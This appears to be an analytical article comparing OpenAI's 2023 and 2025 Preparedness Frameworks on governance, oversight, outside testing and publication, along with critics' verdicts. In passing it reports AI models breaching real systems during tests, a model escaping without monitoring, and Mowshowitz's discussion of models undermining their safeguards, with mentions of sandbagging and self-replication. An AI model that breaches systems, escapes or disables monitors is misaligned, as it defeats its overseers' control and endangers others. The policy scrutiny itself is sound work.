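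Anthropic reserved a similar freedom before OpenAI did. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and make the case to the US government for regulation. OpenAI didn't promise to seek regulation, but its clause was stricter in one respect, because it committed OpenAI to staying more protective than the other developer, which Anthropic's policy didn't do.

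In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This goes further than OpenAI's clause, which keeps the original requirement in force until OpenAI confirms that a particular rival has weaker safeguards.

Google DeepMind presented the safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set no conditions like OpenAI's for departing from them.

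### Has OpenAI used the clause?

OpenAI had not announced an adjustment under the clause by early December 2026. Because the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has never invoked it.

Astra's safeguards were expensive and had delayed its release, so the release was an obvious occasion for OpenAI to argue that a rival had already made similar capabilities available. OpenAI instead justified it by describing its own protections. When the company announced tighter controls in August, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki cited development elsewhere as a reason for urgency, not for lower standards. Axios quoted him on the need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

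Axios also reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its models breaching real systems during tests. OpenAI might have cited this as a sign of a competitor's weak safeguards, but it would have had trouble showing that its own were more protective, because its models had just breached Hugging Face in the same way.

OpenAI may also rarely need the clause. It has published few pass marks and no Critical standard, so it could accept weaker safeguards without departing from any stated requirement. The SAG's use of baseline risk is even harder to check. The public account of Astra's safeguards doesn't mention rivals' deployments, but it summarizes a longer internal report, and the SAG can consider the baseline without recording it in either document.

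## Who decides, who checks and who is told?

Many of the rules described so far depend on judgements made by people at OpenAI, such as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk or whether a rival's safeguards are weaker. Other people therefore need to be able to catch mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI left the same people in charge of the decisions, reduced what the Board and OpenAI's staff are told automatically, and made outside checks optional. But it also promised to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, which the 2023 framework had not required.

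| Matter | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Leadership decides; the Board may reverse | The same | Unchanged |
| Choosing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the Board | Leadership | Loosened |
| Team responsible for the work | Preparedness team, with five listed duties | None named | Loosened |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the Board | One for each covered deployment, to the SAG | Loosened |
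| Documents for the Board | Sent without the Board having to ask | On request | Loosened |
| Internal records | Reports and decisions | Reports to the SAG, and the SAG's decision and reasoning | Loosened on leadership's decisions; otherwise essentially unchanged |
| Employees' access | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary, on request | Loosened |
| Reporting violations | None | Any employee may report; OpenAI must investigate | New, and stricter |
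| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | None | Loosened |
| Review of the framework | No schedule | At least once a year | New, and stricter |
| Outside checks | Independent audits, as often as OpenAI decides | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted | Loosened |
| Publication | Not required | Results, reasoning and safeguards for major deployments | New, and stricter |

### Who makes the decision

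In both versions, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends and leadership decides. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, and the Board may reverse leadership's decision or order a different course.

In 2023, OpenAI's leadership appointed the SAG's members and Chair "in consultation with the BoD" (the Board of Directors). The 2025 framework keeps leadership's power to appoint them but omits the consultation. Members serve for a year and leadership may reappoint them, so a CEO who found an adviser inconvenient could wait for the term to end and not reappoint them.

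The Chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". If the SAG had seven members and six opposed a release that the Chair supported, the Chair could apparently still send leadership a favourable recommendation in the group's name. This was also possible under the 2023 version, but that version required leadership to consult the Board about who the Chair would be.

OpenAI also expanded the SAG's role in 2025. The 2023 framework made the Board responsible for overseeing how leadership implemented it. Under the 2025 version, the SAG and the head of the safety organization oversee the framework's "design, implementation, and adherence", while the Board's committee keeps an "oversight role" that OpenAI describes only briefly. An internal group with explicit responsibility for compliance is useful, but leadership appoints the group that must, among other things, oversee leadership's own compliance.

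In 2025, OpenAI gave leadership one new explicit duty, to provide the resources for implementing the framework, including for extra work on safeguards "where necessary". OpenAI didn't set a minimum budget or staffing level.

### What the Board finds out without asking

The Board's power to reverse a decision is of little use if it doesn't know about the decision in time. Both frameworks promise "visibility into processes" and allow reports to be demanded from leadership. The 2023 version gave these rights to the whole Board, and the 2025 version gives them to its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI made a bigger change to what the directors receive without asking. Under the 2023 framework, this included:

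- the Preparedness team's monthly report
- a copy of each case that the SAG Chair forwarded to leadership
- "appropriate documentation (i.e., without needing to proactively ask)", so that the Board would be "fully informed"

OpenAI's own summary of its plans, which Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, was more specific about timing. In it, OpenAI promised that the SAG would send all reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". The company had an obvious reason to specify this, because a month earlier the Board had dismissed CEO Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days.

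OpenAI dropped all three items in 2025. Suppose the SAG advises against releasing a model, but leadership overrules it on a Friday and releases the model on Monday. Under the 2023 framework, the directors would have received the SAG's advice when leadership did and could have stepped in before the release. Under the 2025 framework, they would have to ask for the advice, and they might not know there was anything to ask about.

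The committee may well receive these documents anyway. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, which it could hardly do without regular information. But the 2025 framework mentions neither the power to delay a release nor any routine reporting to support it, so OpenAI could change both without revising the framework.

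OpenAI also narrowed its promise to keep internal records. In 2023, it promised to document "reports and decisions", which would include leadership's decisions. In 2025, it promised to document reports made to the SAG and the SAG's "decision and reasoning". Recording the SAG's reasoning is not really new, because the 2023 framework already required the Chair to send leadership a rationale with each case.

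The 2025 clause doesn't require a record of why leadership rejected the SAG's advice or acted without it. OpenAI's new duty to publish its reasoning should make up for this when leadership decides to release a major model, but not when it decides to continue training a dangerous model or to use one only inside the company.

### The Preparedness team and its monthly report

In 2023, OpenAI listed "a dedicated team 'on the ground'" as one of three aims for its procedures. It gave the Preparedness team five duties: maintaining the Scorecard, watching for unknown dangers, checking that the risk levels still made sense, forecasting, and writing the monthly report.

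The 2025 framework doesn't name the Preparedness team. OpenAI refers to "our team" when describing who develops the tests, and otherwise mostly writes "we". The Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report replaced the monthly report and are probably more thorough. But OpenAI writes them for particular deployments, while the monthly report was due even when OpenAI wasn't about to release anything. A six-month training run could therefore pass without any report to the SAG.

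The SAG Chair, leadership or the Board could change the monthly schedule "as needed", but someone would still have had to decide to make the reports less frequent.

The absence of a named team became important in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and had described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

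OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, separate people lead the work on separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin, whose article first appeared without a comment from OpenAI, concluded that no single team "now holds the whole picture".

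Under the 2023 framework, this dispute would have been about compliance. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI would have had to revise the framework or give the five duties to another dedicated team. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may organize the work however it likes. The SAG still considers all the dangers together, but mainly when a deployment comes up for review.

The spokesperson's list also covers the three Tracked Categories and no others, so it doesn't show who, if anyone, leads work on the Research Categories, such as sandbagging and self-replication. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still listed a "Head of Preparedness" among those who could propose changes to it, but the spokesperson didn't mention that post either.

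### What employees can see and report

In 2023, OpenAI promised that the framework's reports and decisions, and any audit records, would be "visible" within the company, though it could redact them where it was keeping research secret from some staff. In 2025, it wrote that employees may "request and receive a summary" of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

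The 2025 rule is clearly looser. Under the 2023 rule, an engineer who suspected that a biology test was too easy could open the report and check how the testers ran it, unless that part was redacted. Under the 2025 rule, she has to ask somebody for a summary, which may not go into that much detail and need not include what leadership decided. Asking also reveals that she is looking into the matter.

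OpenAI has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A full report on a model rated High for biology might reveal which questions the model answers well and which safeguards are weakest, and a large company can't assume that every employee is trustworthy. But the redactions allowed under the 2023 framework already dealt with much of this problem.

Under the 2025 framework, any employee may use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a problem with its implementation. OpenAI must track and "appropriately investigate" these reports, and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if they turn out to be true. The 2023 framework had no such procedure.

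OpenAI must also investigate violations that are "otherwise identified", which seems to include allegations from outsiders, such as the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI doesn't have to send the findings to the Board or publish them, and it doesn't say who investigates complaints about leadership.

### The end of the yearly drills

OpenAI called safety drills "a critical part of this process" in 2023. The SAG would call for them, with a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency and build "muscle memory". OpenAI also wanted to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". A drill might test whether a junior employee would stop an expensive training run late at night, and whether a manager would support the decision.

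In the 2025 change log, OpenAI said it would "deprioritize" drills because it was moving to a "more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards. "Deprioritize" suggests that some drills would continue, but the rest of the framework doesn't mention them, so OpenAI no longer has to hold any.

Red-teaming isn't a good substitute for the yearly exercise, because it tests different things. A red team might find that a monitor misses one attack in ten, but it usually won't discover that the person who receives the alert doesn't know whom to call or has no authority to shut anything down. OpenAI could easily have kept both, since the exercise takes little time compared with continuous testing.

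It's hard to say whether drills would have helped in July 2026. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, so staff would have received no alert, however well they had practised. A drill about an escaped model might have exposed that gap earlier, if someone had asked how staff would learn of the escape. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin, said after the breach that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected," which is roughly the reasoning behind drills.

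OpenAI's newer monitoring procedures depend even more on quick human decisions, because staff have only half an hour to respond to the most serious alerts. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers how OpenAI detects, ranks and investigates incidents and reports them to the authorities. OpenAI "may" review an incident afterwards to record what it learned, but it doesn't commit to rehearsing the plan.

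### Did OpenAI carry out its yearly review?

In 2025, OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" the framework "for continued sufficiency at least once a year". The 2023 framework had no such deadline. OpenAI replaced it after 16 months, so a yearly rule would have required a review about four months before the 2025 version appeared.

Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team "or any other team" could use the monthly report to argue for a revision to the framework, but had to summarize the evidence for and against it. In 2025, OpenAI kept the Safety Advisory Group's role in reviewing proposals but dropped the requirement to present both sides. That requirement would have been useful for a controversial change such as removing persuasion from the tracked risk categories.

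The first yearly review was due by 15 April 2026, but OpenAI has not announced that it took place. Six weeks after the deadline, OpenAI introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* without mentioning a completed review or a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI missed the deadline. It may have reviewed the text and decided that no update was necessary, and the clause doesn't require it to tell anyone. In February 2026, however, OpenAI had called the clause on misalignment safeguards ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. The review due two months later was the obvious time to do so. Either OpenAI didn't carry out that review, or it did and left the ambiguity in place.

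The revision OpenAI announced in August 2026 doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI attributed its concern to the Hugging Face breach and early results for Astra, not to a scheduled review.

The corresponding rule in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is easier to check, because OpenAI must publish material changes and its reasons for them. OpenAI must also present those changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the European rules. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't followed the European code, it must write and carry out a plan to correct this. But these duties cover only the newer policy, which refers readers back to the 2025 framework for details of who approves a deployment.

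### Outside checks

OpenAI's promise of outside checks was much stronger in 2023 than in 2025. In 2023, the company wrote that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the Scorecard evaluations and the corresponding safeguards. The auditors would either reproduce OpenAI's results or review its methods, "to ensure accurate reporting of results".

The promise required OpenAI to have its evaluations audited, but the SAG decided how often, so OpenAI could have held one audit every five years and still complied.

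The 2025 framework has three provisions on outside experts, all of which leave the choice to OpenAI:

- Outsiders will test a model's capabilities if "we deem" that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".
- Outsiders will stress-test the safeguards if OpenAI considers this warranted and "high quality third-party testing is available". OpenAI "may" seek this out particularly for models above the High threshold.
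- The SAG "may opt" to get an independent opinion on the evidence it receives.

The purpose of outside checks also changed. An auditor under the 2023 framework would have examined OpenAI's own work, while an outside tester under the 2025 framework runs additional tests, which OpenAI may decide whether to request based on its own Capabilities Report. If a mistake in an automated biology test made a dangerous model look harmless, an auditor who reproduced the test might find the mistake. Under the 2025 framework, the same result could lead OpenAI not to request outside tests.

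The 2025 framework also omits OpenAI's 2023 promise to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". OpenAI still consults outside researchers and the US government, "where appropriate", about which dangers to track, but that doesn't require giving them access to a model.

#### What OpenAI has done in practice

OpenAI used many outside testers while the 2023 framework was in force. According to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, to prepare GPT-4o. They had access to versions of the model at different stages of training over several months. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI also listed work with the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, and US and UK government evaluations of o1-preview and o1.

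Most of this work wasn't an audit in the 2023 sense, because red teamers look for problems in a model and don't check whether its developer reported its own results accurately. The February update on OpenAI's safety commitments doesn't mention an audit of the Scorecard, although it would have been a natural place to report one. OpenAI may never have kept its promise of an audit, in which case the loosening in 2025 brought the text closer to the company's existing practice.

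Outside testing continued after OpenAI weakened the duty. The UK AI Security Institute looked for jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and several organisations tested GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's review of how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss came closest to the kind of audit in the 2023 framework, because METR examined the company's methods and recommended changes. OpenAI has therefore done more than its framework requires. But discretionary checks are still least dependable when they matter most, such as when a competitor is about to launch a similar model and the outside testers want another two weeks.

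OpenAI's wording weakened further in May 2026, when the *Frontier Governance Framework* said that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators, without saying when it would have to. In October, OpenAI's policy paper on cyber defence, which also discussed the Hugging Face breach, urged governments to support independent assessments and to give public institutions the means to test models before release. If governments did this, outside testing would no longer depend on OpenAI's choice. In the meantime, OpenAI could commit to outside testing by restoring the word "will" and setting a schedule.

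### What the public finds out

OpenAI clearly made its publication rules stricter between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 framework didn't require OpenAI to publish the Scorecard, and it mentioned system cards (the safety reports OpenAI publishes about its models) only as an existing practice.

For major deployments, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to publish:

- the scope of its testing
- the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category
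- its reasoning for the decision to deploy
- any other information about the model that was decisive
- its safeguards, if the model is above the High threshold

OpenAI may redact or summarize this "where necessary", for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The exception is sensible for details that would help an attacker. Intellectual property is a more doubtful reason, because it could cover almost anything about how OpenAI built the model, and OpenAI decides what is necessary.

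The clause is also weak because it doesn't define a "major" deployment and sets no deadline. When OpenAI announced the new framework, it seemed to set one by promising to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for six earlier systems. But those six included GPT-4o and deep research, whose system cards came out well after their first release.

| System | First release | System card |
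|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | August 2024 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | Same day |

When OpenAI publishes a safety report late, outsiders can't point out serious flaws in its tests until people are already using the model. The public had used GPT-4o for nearly three months before its report came out. For deep research, OpenAI at least limited access at first and promised to publish the system card before expanding it. Neither delay broke the 2023 framework, which did not require publication, and neither would clearly break the 2025 clause.

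#### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "major"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the day before it published the 2025 framework, so the new rule didn't yet apply, but the case shows why the wording matters. OpenAI explained the missing safety report by saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. That would excuse the omission under the promise in the announcement, which covers frontier models, but wouldn't fully excuse it under the framework's clause, which covers "major deployments".

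A model slightly weaker than OpenAI's best isn't at the frontier, but releasing it to thousands of companies could well be a major deployment. OpenAI might reply that a deployment is major only if it adds new risk. If OpenAI had already published a report on a more capable model, readers might have learned little about severe dangers from a second report on GPT-4.1. A two-page summary explaining this would have avoided most of the dispute and let outsiders check whether GPT-4.1 was weaker in every Tracked Category.

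#### Publication in 2026

OpenAI's practice has improved since 2024. The launch page for *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialized model for finding and fixing security flaws, links to a system card, so OpenAI no longer seems to reserve these reports for its general-purpose flagships. But a model built for security research is an obvious candidate for a system card, so this case is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat another model like GPT-4.1.

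OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating weeks before the release, earlier than its framework required. It wrote that it was "important to be transparent with the public". The 2025 framework requires disclosure only for major deployments, so OpenAI could have waited until the launch, or said nothing at all if it had used Astra only internally in a way that didn't count as a major deployment.

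Publication has also made it easier to hold OpenAI to its other promises. The Midas Project was able to make its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, because OpenAI had explained in the system card how it read the clause on misalignment. Without the card, outsiders would probably not have known that there was any question about whether OpenAI had followed the clause.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds the deadline that the 2025 clause lacks. In it, OpenAI says it documents its risk assessments in a model report and also publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches".

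This promise covers loss of control, so it probably matters most for the Midas Project's second allegation, about unpublished risk assessments for Astra. The 2025 framework requires capability results only for the Tracked Categories, which include self-improvement but not loss of control as a whole. Under the newer policy, the dispute may depend on how much OpenAI has to publish to meet the requirement for "details".

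## How did analysts who read the text reach their verdicts?

The closest readers of the 2025 framework reached verdicts that seem to contradict one another. Zach Stein-Perlman's ailabwatch review called it "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", while Mowshowitz thought it felt "on net like a step backwards". Coggins and colleagues concluded that it doesn't guarantee any safety practice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared individual commitments across the two versions and found that OpenAI had weakened or dropped 30 and strengthened two. OpenAI itself had promised "stronger requirements" in its announcement.

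They weren't all answering the same question. Some asked whether OpenAI had improved its policy, and others asked whether the policy was good enough.

| Reader | Texts read | Standard | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman | Both | The 2023 text, and what would keep dangerous models safe | Change and adequacy |
| Mowshowitz | Both | The 2023 text, and what would work against models smarter than people | Change and adequacy |
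| Coggins and colleagues | 2025 only | What people at OpenAI could still do despite the text | Adequacy |
| Zhu | Both | Each commitment in the 2023 text | Change |
| OpenAI | Both | Its own earlier approach | Change |

### Stein-Perlman: better than before, still inadequate

Stein-Perlman judged the 2025 framework better than the 2023 version but still inadequate. Both judgments can be true because the first compares the two versions, while the second compares the 2025 version with an adequate policy. Stein-Perlman also called the framework "underspecified", a separate complaint that OpenAI left too much open for readers to tell how strict some parts are.

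In judging the change, Stein-Perlman gave most weight to the new rules on misaligned models inside OpenAI. He also approved of some changes that other critics disliked:

- Removing persuasion seemed right to him, although he was still somewhat worried about manipulation by models.
- He was glad to see the end of "unknown unknowns", a category that he said had never made sense.
- He called the clause on rivals' weaker safeguards good. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but he preferred a public promise to none. He also thought the clause might make it cheaper for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

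In judging adequacy, he gave most weight to the missing level of assurance, the weak methods for showing that a model is aligned, and the lack of a written response to Critical capabilities. He thought the old text was better on forecasting. He also thought OpenAI could have made up for some of these weaknesses by adding a safety margin to its test results, to allow for what better prompting or tests might reveal. He preferred this to trying to finish every test before a release, because OpenAI had rushed its tests in the past to avoid delays.

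His verdict also depends on OpenAI's record. He wrote that the company had ignored its 2023 promises to have its evaluations audited and to test fine-tuned models, so he saw little loss when it dropped them. He described the new, optional outside testing as "weaker but more honest". On fine-tuning, he was more certain than Steven Adler. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also warn against inferring a company's practice from the wording of its framework, because the company may strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public text, or do the opposite.

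Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI to do "whatever leadership wants", regardless of the decision rules. A reader who trusted the company more could accept all his points about the wording and still be less alarmed, because a vague standard does less damage if careful people apply it.

### Mowshowitz: a clearer plan that he doesn't believe in

Mowshowitz reread his 2023 review before comparing the two versions, and stood by essentially all of it. He credited the new version with several gains:

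- better definitions of the biological and chemical thresholds
- a fuller account of what OpenAI would do with a High model
- work on safeguards before a model reaches a threshold
- tests that match the conditions of a particular release, although he pointed out that the result then holds only under those conditions
- a duty to tell the public if OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival

Most of the losses he listed concerned scope. OpenAI had dropped persuasion, downgraded autonomy and self-replication, and stopped treating unknown dangers as a category. He also regretted losing the low and medium levels, and the plain rule that OpenAI could not release a high-risk model or continue training a critical-risk one.

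Mowshowitz called that last loss "a rather large retreat on the commitments", and soon afterwards "not a functional change". Both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once safeguards had reduced the risk, so the rule itself had not changed. But OpenAI had not explained in 2023 how it would reduce the risk. Mowshowitz had hoped that writing the plan down would make the company see that its existing safeguards were too weak, and that it would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model. He lost that hope when OpenAI wrote in its 2025 change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

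#### His objections to the basic approach

Mowshowitz mainly disagrees with the method of listing plausible harms and choosing safeguards for each. He thinks this can work for models whose actions people can anticipate, but not for a model smarter than the people writing the list. He also doubts that ordinary layers of protection, such as filters, monitoring and identity checks, will do more than delay harm. He knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for a Critical model. OpenAI has since released a Critical model, Astra, with these kinds of protection, but it has been available for only three months, too short a time to settle the argument.

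Mowshowitz was most alarmed by OpenAI's plan for models that undermine their safeguards. The plan's potential response is to make the safeguards robust to whatever ability or tendency to undermine them OpenAI discovers. Mowshowitz replied that a highly capable model actively working against its safeguards is misaligned and dangerous, and that nobody should consider releasing it. His objection is convincing for a model that tries to undermine its safeguards, but less so for one that merely could, since any good hacking model might be able to disable a monitor. OpenAI named both cases, as "capability and/or propensity", but gave the same response for each. It could have met much of his objection by treating them separately.

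On governance, he wanted the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership and the Board each to have a veto over training and releases. The 2023 framework didn't provide for this either, so his criticism applies equally to both versions.

Mowshowitz also praised the new text for being "very clear that it does not commit OpenAI to anything". That description seems wrong, because OpenAI mentions "meeting our commitments" in the introduction, uses "must" for the safeguards on High models, and sets up a procedure for investigating violations. Leadership can rewrite the framework, as he says, but OpenAI has still made commitments in it.

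He found "a lot to like" and thanked OpenAI for publishing its plans. He thought the framework suited the dangers of slightly better models but not those of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That objection would also have applied to the 2023 version, so his view that OpenAI had gone backwards rests mainly on the dangers it stopped tracking and on its confidence in ordinary safeguards.

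### Coggins and colleagues: what the text lets people do

Coggins and colleagues published their analysis in September 2025. They list as a limitation that they read only the 2025 framework. Because they didn't grade the 2023 version, their results can't show whether OpenAI became stricter or laxer.

The analysts first compared OpenAI's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 1,600 risks from research papers and reports into 24 categories. They then graded how each of the framework's provisions for leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Board's Safety and Security Committee affects the people concerned. The grades ranged from "allows" to "demands", and also included "discourages" and "refuses".

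#### How many risks does the framework cover?

| What the framework does | Categories, out of 24 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities |
| Requests some research | 3 | Models pursuing their own goals; competition between developers |
| Only allows evaluation | 18 | Disinformation; toxic content; environmental harm |

OpenAI therefore prioritized evaluation in three categories, one eighth of the total, and only for some of the risks within them. In the weapons and cyberattacks category, for example, the framework doesn't call for tests for lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. Biological, chemical and cyber threats, which make up two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, all fall into that category. The third Tracked Category, self-improvement, accounts for the other two prioritized categories.

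The share is low mostly because the policy is meant to be narrow. Many of the 18 remaining categories, such as unequal performance across groups or lower job quality, could hardly cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The company also tests for some of them outside the framework. Coggins and colleagues mention that it tested o3 and o4-mini for bias, hallucinations and scheming, among other things.

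The 2023 framework would probably not cover many more of the repository's 24 categories. Because it tracked persuasion, it would add disinformation and influence at scale, and perhaps fraud and targeted manipulation, for a total of five. But the categories vary greatly in importance, so a small difference in the count could still reflect an important loss.

#### What may leadership do?

Coggins and colleagues found that the framework leaves the CEO in control at nearly every step, from appointing the SAG to rejecting its advice. The one provision they graded as "refuses" also favours leadership, because it gives the SAG no power to block a decision. They considered the Board committee's oversight weak.

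They could have strengthened their case by citing another clause, which makes leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks". If leadership decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, it has a large say in whether safeguards are sufficient.

They also went too far in places. They wrote that CEO Sam Altman "currently co-leads" the Board committee, citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its formation, but Altman had left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body. Leadership's power to make a decision also doesn't give it permission to break the framework's rules. If it released a High model that it knew had inadequate safeguards, it would violate the framework, even if only the Board could stop it. This distinction matters little for affordance theory, which is about what people are able to do, but it matters a lot to an employee who wants to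 report a violation.

The paper's title states that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation. This conclusion follows almost automatically from the paper's strict definition of "demands", so it would also apply to the 2023 framework and to every rival's policy.

#### Does the framework encourage the release of Medium models?

Another of their main findings is that the 2025 framework "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. They concluded this because OpenAI removed the low and medium levels. They added that OpenAI had already released its o1 model with Medium ratings for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks.

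The first of three problems with this inference is that the 2023 framework already allowed these releases. A model that scored medium without safeguards could be released without them, and OpenAI released o1 on that basis. Deleting the label in 2025 therefore didn't give the company any new freedom to release such models.

"Encourages" is also too strong by the paper's own standards. Coggins and colleagues gave the neutral grade, "allows", to risks the framework doesn't address, such as the 18 categories above. The framework has not addressed medium capabilities since 2025, so they should get the same grade. The provisions on the SAG are a better argument for "encourages", because the SAG may recommend no further action for a model below the thresholds and should keep its recommendations "non-disruptive". But the paper bases its finding about leadership on the deleted labels.

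The phrase "Medium capabilities for severe harm" combines a risk level from the 2023 framework with a definition from the 2025 one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology. It might have been wrong, but removing the Medium label isn't evidence for or against that claim.

A narrower criticism of both versions is reasonable. OpenAI doesn't have to add any safeguards under the framework until a model reaches High, and Coggins and colleagues recommend a lower trigger.

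### Zhu: counting the changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, directly measured the direction of change in the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. The study treats each promise as a separate commitment, whether its verb is "must" or only "may". It counts a change as material if it affects the commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength or consequence, or the information the company must disclose.

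Zhu traced 41 commitments from OpenAI's 2023 framework:

- 9 had not changed materially.
- 30 had become weaker or had left the framework.
- 2 had become stronger.

The 2025 framework also contained 10 new commitments. Of the 32 old commitments that changed, 94% became weaker or disappeared, compared with 75% for all the revisions in the study. The figure for Anthropic's version 3.0 was 93%.

Zhu's count is the best quantitative evidence that OpenAI loosened its framework, but 94% probably overstates how much. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and weaker in another, so a security duty with more specific practices but a vaguer deadline would count as weakened. The percentage also leaves out the 10 new commitments, where many of the improvements in a rewritten document are likely to appear. Even if all 10 made the framework stricter, 30 changes would have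 weakened it and only 12 would have strengthened it.

Every commitment also counts equally, so losing a yearly drill matters as much as losing a limit on releases. Stein-Perlman believed, roughly, that a few important gains outweighed many small losses, and a count like this can't show whether that is true.

Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. No other person coded the texts independently. Repeated runs of the model agreed closely on whether commitments had become stronger or weaker, so chance errors are unlikely to explain a ratio of 30 to two.

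Zhu also checked how well companies describe their own revisions. OpenAI's account fully identified 18 of its 42 material changes, including the additions. For another 14, it mentioned the subject but not what had changed or in which direction, and it omitted the other 10. Mowshowitz was therefore right to warn readers about the change log. Most other companies did worse, though. Of the eight revisions Zhu traced for this comparison that came with a company account, only two had a larger share of their changes fully identified.

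### OpenAI's own case, and other favourable readings

OpenAI did not claim that the framework had become stricter overall. In its announcement, it used "stronger requirements" only for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. It described the other changes as a "sharper focus" and "clearer operational guidance", which don't necessarily mean stricter rules. It did promise to make the work "more actionable, rigorous, and transparent".

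The argument behind this is in the framework's introduction. OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been safe to release because of their own limitations. It expected to have more dangerous models soon, and would then have to rely on safeguards, which take more planning than measuring what a model can do. A policy for that period needs to explain how OpenAI will choose safeguards and check that they work, and the 2023 framework contained little about either.

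This is a good argument for the Safeguards Report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI relaxed the rules on measurement at the same time. A company that relies on safeguards has a greater need to know early when a model will require them, so forecasts and tests during training should have become more important.

OpenAI also argued that a high bar for severe harm lets it give the worst dangers "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Dropping some dangers could help OpenAI guard against the rest if it moved staff and money to that work, but the framework doesn't commit the company to doing so.

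Goldman and Kahn reported that several outside experts had also praised OpenAI on social media for publishing the update voluntarily, making its categories clearer, and putting more emphasis on threats such as self-replication and the evasion of safeguards. The last point is only partly right, because OpenAI gave self-replication its own heading but removed its threshold.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it useful for companies to share their approach to risk openly, but concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far". Despite his complaint about fine-tuned models, Adler gave OpenAI credit for writing an update that nobody strictly required.

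### Old text or ideal text?

Several of the apparent disagreements disappear when one separates the two comparisons.

| Provision | Compared with 2023 | Compared with an ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models inside OpenAI | Stein-Perlman: much better than the old single sentence | Mowshowitz: OpenAI may assume a model is misaligned and rely on containing it |
| Release of High models | Mowshowitz: no functional change | Mowshowitz: the safeguards probably won't hold |
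| Models below High | OpenAI could already release them | Coggins and colleagues: safeguards should begin sooner |
| Leadership's final say | Unchanged | Coggins and colleagues: too much depends on one person's judgement |

On misalignment, for example, Stein-Perlman could agree that containment is a poor substitute for an aligned model, and Mowshowitz could agree that a weak rule is better than almost none.

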